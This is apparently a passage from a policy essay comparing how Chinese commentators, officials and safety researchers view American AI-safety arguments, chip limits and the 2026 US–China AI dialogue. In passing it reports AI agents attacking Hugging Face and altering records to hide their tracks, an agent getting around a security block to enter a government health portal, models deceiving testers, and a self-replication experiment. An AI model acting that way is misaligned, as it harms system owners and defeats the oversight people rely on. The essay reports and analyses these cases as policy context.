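If American safety talk mainly serves to protect American AI companies, we should expect those companies and their staff to ask for limits on rivals and resist limits on themselves. Several events after the essay tested this prediction.

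Five days after it appeared, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. That development includes work by the signers' own employers, so the letter fits poorly with the thesis that American AI safety protects American companies.

Amodei's proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, followed on September 12 and contains support for both sides. Amodei wants companies to admit outside evaluators first, then the leading AI companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards, and finally governments with different political systems to coordinate. But he also says that, at least in the near term, any slowdown should preserve the lead of the United States and its allies, and he wants tighter limits on chips, distillation and access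 to model weights. His reason is that China could gain a geopolitical advantage if only the United States restrained itself, so he also wants strict verification of any agreement. Xinzhi Guanchasuo attributed this assumption to American safety advocates, disguised as universal reason, but Amodei states it openly and argues for it.

Jinduan objects that only two to five companies could afford the auditors, lawyers and lobbyists such a system would require. Cai Cuihong told Guancha.cn a month earlier that American startups have the same fear about safety evaluations. Altman's answer is to regulate only frontier models, which would exempt most startups but not Moonshot or any newcomer hoping to catch up with the leaders.

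In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asked for laws that would bind Anthropic too, including mandatory outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Sacks called the plan regulatory capture. The delay is a real self-imposed restriction, but a small one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

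### How Guancha covered the slowdown

Guancha's first report on Amodei's September proposal, *Anthropic首席执行官：应放慢提升AI模型能力的速度* (2026) ("Anthropic CEO: we should slow the improvement of AI models"), was neutral. It was based on a Fox News story, quoted the warning that AI could outrun human control, and noted that Altman and Elon Musk agreed. It did not mention China or protectionism.

The next day's article was sharper in tone. Its headline, "AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国", means roughly "Brake on AI or no brake, they always drag in China". Guancha described an American technology world that fears both losing control of AI and being overtaken by China. It accurately set out Amodei's three steps and his condition about the American lead, then quoted Sacks, who said that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down by themselves if they really thought their models were dangerous. Trump opposed any slowdown, and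 Guancha noted that he too cited the need to beat China.

Guancha's article misleadingly presents a statement by Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, as a response to Americans who hype the China issue, including AI companies. Mao spoke on September 11, the day before Amodei published his proposal, so she can't have been answering it. She may have had in mind a September 10 report in which Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distillation.

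The same article takes loss of control fairly seriously. It cites a Reuters Breakingviews column which argued that AI may already have begun to escape control, and that Washington should face this instead of stressing competition. But Guancha introduces the column as a comment on the risks of America's headlong AI boom, and follows it with the economist Joseph Stiglitz's warning about a financial bubble. Chinese developers are not part of this discussion. The July essay similarly concedes that fears about cyberattacks, biological weapons and unpredictable superintelligence are "not entirely without basis", then returns at once to the question of who benefits.

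Cai, an interviewee rather than a Guancha writer, goes further. She thinks the two countries most urgently need to cooperate on preventing AI from causing military miscalculation and "strategic loss of control". She also suggests that they notify each other of serious accidents and develop common tests of whether AI agents depart from human objectives during a task. Chinese safety researchers have similar concerns.

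### Motive and truth

A company can profit from a warning that is true. Jinduan's *阿莫迪的响指* (2026) ("Amodei's finger snap") says that when the front-runners in a race call for a speed limit, either there is a cliff ahead or they want to make their lead permanent, and that the cruelest guess is that both are true.

Motive does affect how much a warning is worth as evidence. Suppose Anthropic would warn of disaster whether or not the danger were real, because warnings keep competitors out. Its warning would then be equally likely in either case, so hearing it should not change a listener's estimate of the danger. Even a perfectly cynical motive would make the warning worthless as evidence, but it would not be a reason to think AI is safer than one thought before.

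The listener then needs evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic's word, and some exists. According to TMTPost, more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents took part in July's attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work on a message board, and some altered records to hide their tracks. OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to want the attack reported. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused them of gambling with people's lives, which seems unlikely to protect their market share. Yudkowsky has books about the danger to sell, but no AI model.

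Motive matters more when a company moves from describing a danger to proposing a remedy, because it can choose the remedy that hurts its rivals most. The Atlantic Council accepts that there are legitimate debates about the security of particular Chinese models but considers a categorical ban imprudent. Xinzhi Guanchasuo is right to ask why the restrictions fall on competitors, and the answer depends on which danger a restriction is meant to address. A developer's nationality matters if the fear is a backdoor planted on a government's orders. But an open model from Amazon is as hard to recall as one from Moonshot, so a rule against Chinese models alone would leave in place the danger that people will lose control of a very capable model or that criminals will misuse it.

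## How Chinese officials and AI-safety researchers differ from Guancha

Chinese officials object to the American restrictions in much the same terms as Guancha. But on July 24, 2026, the day after Xinzhi Guanchasuo's essay appeared, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China was willing to work with the United States on what the two presidents had agreed about AI, according to Xinhua. Chinese AI-safety researchers go further than the officials and want limits on all dangerous models, including those built by Chinese companies.

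### The official position

The Chinese government set out its basic position in the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a year after the first chip controls. The initiative objected to technological monopolies and to unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. It also called for AI to remain under human control, for risk-based testing, and for a larger say for developing countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

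Officials have mostly repeated these points since. In November 2026 a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. Mao said that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not divide the field by ideology or form closed, exclusive circles, according to China News Service. Her colleague Guo Jiakun had said in September that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, Xinhua's Japanese service reported.

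The complaint about "national security" is mainly about trade. After the US government restricted Chinese robots and power inverters in July, Mao said China firmly opposed stretching the concept of national security to suppress Chinese companies, and that protectionism would only hurt American businesses and consumers. The state news site China.com.cn quoted the remark in an article that also covered the proposed ban on Chinese AI models. An official can make this complaint about an inverter or a language model without having a view on how dangerous AI is, so it does not prevent the government from negotiating about AI safety.

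Officials are also franker about open models in technical documents than in speeches. In September 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding guidance. The committee listed loss of human control among AI's risks. It also warned that flaws in a base model spread to whatever developers build on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Guancha's July 2026 report on the Nvidia letter left out a similar warning from the signatories.

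### State media in 2026

State media often argue just as Guancha does. In August 2026 *美国筑起AI墙* ("America builds an AI wall"), a commentary from the state broadcaster CCTV, argued that Washington uses security as a pretext for monopoly. Its main expert was Shen Yi, a Fudan professor who has also hosted a video program for Guancha. Shen said that American politicians want to monopolize AI and computing power to monopolize knowledge, wealth and power, and that cheap Chinese open models give the world an alternative. As evidence, CCTV cited the Nvidia letter and OpenRouter's figures, in which Chinese models took the top five places in July. CCTV did tell its audience that OpenAI and Google had joined the letter's signatories. Five days later the overseas edition of *People's Daily* asked in a headline whom the United States was trapping with its walls.

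The argument that restrictions backfire also appeared early in state media. Global Times' *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) quotes Lü Xiang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, as saying that blockades "will force Chinese companies to accelerate independent R&D". The article appeared in March, a month after Xiong and Amadeu made a similar case on Guancha. Guancha and the state outlets interview academics from the same universities and quote the same American opponents of a ban, so they would probably make similar arguments even if nobody coordinated them.

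By October, after the presidents had met in Washington, CCTV was giving much more attention to the dangers of AI itself. Its *中美AI"拐点"？* (2026) ("A turning point for Chinese and American AI?") described how an OpenAI agent collecting medical data in June hit a security block, found a way around it, and entered an Australian government health portal. The agent obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI noticed only in August and told the Australians in September. CCTV also quoted Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists who worry about advanced AI. Hinton said that no country wants AI to take over, and Bengio had just warned the UN Security Council about losing control of AI.

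All the misbehaving systems in the program were American, though. CCTV also cited unnamed analysts who believe that Washington's voluntary rules for AI companies are meant to preserve American dominance. Viewers could reasonably conclude that loss of control is a serious danger and that American companies are causing it, which is close to the impression Guancha gave in September.

### The dialogue with Washington

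China and the United States first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI. In September, their negotiators discussed AI in the regular trade talks for the first time, Yicai reported, citing China's Commerce Ministry.

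The results came on September 26, after Xi's state visit to the United States. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round in November, and open a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

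The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese Foreign Ministry, when asked about the wording, said it respected the American usage, according to Yangcheng Pai, a Guangzhou news outlet.

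According to Sing Tao Daily, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the visit that the channel would include a hotline and that the two sides wanted a common understanding of major risks such as runaway AI agents. In November he said they would also share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to what Cai Cuihong had recommended in her August interview with Guancha.

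The arrangement is still undeveloped. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Kevin Rudd, the president of the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood the channel was already operating. But in mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Governments also depend on companies to notice incidents, so a hotline would not have helped in June if OpenAI did not discover until August what its agent had done in Australia.

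It is unclear whether the November round took place. When a reporter asked in October when the dialogue would meet and who would attend, Mao referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, according to Xinhua's official account. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favored "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a separate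 session of the dialogue. Officials may have met privately, or the presidents' conversation may have replaced the session.

Bessent also said that American labs had to keep their lead because this was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. The US Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules three days before the summit, and Trump said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. This supports Guancha's view that Washington puts competition with China first, but the Chinese government still went ahead with the talks.

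China's reasons for the AI dialogue were partly diplomatic. Guo described it as part of building a stable relationship with the United States, so China might drop the dialogue if the relationship worsened over another issue, such as Taiwan.

### The researchers' case

China's best-known advocates of AI safety are part of the scientific establishment. Andrew Yao, of Tsinghua University, won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, has chaired the national expert committee on AI governance. Zeng Yi works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

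Zeng gave a short version of their case to the UN Security Council in July 2023. He said that humanity had not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect people, and that finding a solution could take decades. He also said that the AI of the time only seemed intelligent and could not be trusted to make decisions. He argued that making AI safe may take longer than making it capable, so safety work has to start early.

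The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western scientists. Their Shanghai statement of July 2025, which Yao and Hinton signed, warned that some AI systems can already recognize when people are testing them and deceive their developers. More capable systems might therefore pass their tests and later act outside anyone's control. The signatories asked developers to submit models to outside evaluation and show strong evidence of safety before release, and asked governments to agree on red lines for AI behavior that other countries could verify.

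Chinese researchers have tested some of these dangers. Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* in December 2024. They gave software tools to two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, and told each to copy itself. Alibaba's model produced a working copy in 90% of trials and Meta's in 50%.

The title overstates the result. The models had access to their own weights and were following instructions, so the experiment showed that they could copy themselves but not that they would try to escape. Still, anyone can give an open-weight model a copy of its weights, whereas a closed model would first have to steal them from its owner.

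The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025 sets out what developers should do about these worries. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote it with Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety. For each danger, such as cyberattacks, mass manipulation, loss of control or help with biological weapons, they set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk. A developer may deploy a model normally if it stays below both lines. Past the yellow line, the developer should add safeguards and control who can use the model. Past the red line, the developer should suspend deployment or even development.

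The laboratory then tested leading models and found that none had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line on persuasion, and for most models the laboratory could not rule out that they had crossed it on biological and chemical risks. Some reasoning models had also crossed it on deception or self-replication. In an updated report in early 2026, the laboratory added experiments on how AI agents change as they expand their own memory and tools. The first results predate both Kimi K3 and the attack on Hugging Face.

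Some of the researchers' proposals are more drastic. Yao and Xue co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science*, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, with Bengio, Hinton and others. It urged large AI companies to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety and ethics, and governments to be ready to license the most capable systems or halt their development. In October 2025 Yao signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

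Yao's position is closer to Yudkowsky's than to Amodei's. Xinzhi Guanchasuo portrayed Yudkowsky's fears as an American ideology that serves American companies, but Yao, one of China's most honored computer scientists, shares enough of them to want a ban on superintelligence. Yao spent much of his career in the United States and moves in the same international circles as Bengio, which might explain how he came to this view, but it is hard to see how a worldwide ban would help OpenAI.

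Di Dongsheng, who teaches international relations at Renmin University, doubts that superintelligence is coming. In *China's AI Strategy*, written in September 2025, he compared the American pursuit of it to Daoists seeking immortality, and suggested that AI might approach that goal forever without reaching it. He wants China to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to spread its open models in developing countries, "even at a loss if necessary". He also worries about mass unemployment, and about a society divided between those who control AI and those it controls. If Di is right about superintelligence, Zeng's fear is at least premature. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not superintelligent, and the yellow lines on cyberattacks and biological weapons would matter even if AI never became superintelligent.

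### The three voices compared

| Question | Guancha's writers | Chinese officials | Chinese safety researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could AI escape human control? | Perhaps, but they discuss it mostly as an American problem | Yes, so states must keep it under human control | Yes, and tests of Chinese and American models already show warning signs |
| Do powerful open-weight models need limits? | They stress the benefits and oppose American bans | They promote open models but warn of misuse in technical guidance | Release should depend on a model's risks, though few demand closed models |
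| Does rivalry or shared risk come first? | Rivalry | Both, depending on the occasion | Shared risk |
| What should China ask of its own labs? | To innovate and share their models | To register public services and control their content | To accept outside tests and stop at red lines |

Xi, Zeng and Xinzhi Guanchasuo differ mostly in emphasis on the question of human control. Xi and Zeng both want people to stay in charge, and Xinzhi Guanchasuo does not dismiss the danger of losing control. But the emphasis affects what people think should be done. If American recklessness is the cause of runaway AI, only American companies need to change. The Fudan experiment suggests that the problem is not confined to American companies, since Alibaba's model copied itself more reliably than Meta's.

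The researchers have not pressed their disagreement with Guancha over open models. Under the Shanghai framework, a developer should control who uses a model that has crossed a yellow line, which is impossible once the weights are public. Yet Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes open-weight models itself. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who takes part in the safety dialogues, argued in Paris in February 2025 that openness makes AI safer because everybody can look for faults. Bengio replied that criminals can use an open model too. In *Nature* that September, DeepSeek's researchers conceded part of his point, writing that further training could weaken a public model's safety protections.

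Fu's argument is good for faults that someone can fix, such as a bug in the software around a model. It is weaker for a model that can help make a weapon, because nobody can recall the faulty version. The researchers' own framework seems to imply a stricter policy on open weights than most of them have publicly demanded. They may think current models are still safe enough to publish, or they may not want to challenge a national policy that favors open source.

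Rivalry and cooperation are easier to reconcile than Guancha's coverage suggests. CCTV compared the new channel to the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, though neither intended to end the Cold War. Chinese officials can therefore denounce chip controls and discuss runaway agents without contradicting themselves. The researchers' real disagreement with Guancha is about what to do while the rivalry continues. They want rules that both countries can verify, whereas Xinzhi Guanchasuo mostly asks who benefits from the rules.

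The sharpest difference concerns China's own labs. The demands in Guancha's main texts on AI safety are aimed at Washington and Silicon Valley. Under government rules from 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must assess its safety and register it. Much of the required testing concerns what the chatbot says, including whether it respects "core socialist values". The rules don't apply to models that a company keeps to itself. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. Neither the rules nor the commitments amount to the outside testing that the Shanghai signatories want before a powerful model is released.

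China also lacks a central institute to do the testing. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which started in February 2025 as a counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, is a network of existing bodies such as Tsinghua and Zeng's institute. It represents China abroad and advises at home, but has no power to stop a release. Its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) puts development before safety.

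The researchers also work within political limits. Many belong to state institutions or advise the government, and they depend on its approval for funding and foreign contacts. They can safely call for human control of AI, since Xi does too. Attacking censorship, the Chinese military's use of AI or a leading Chinese company by name would be much riskier, so their silence on these subjects is weak evidence of what they think. A researcher who resigned from a Chinese lab and denounced it in public, as Jacob Coxon did with Anthropic, would have more to fear than losing a job.
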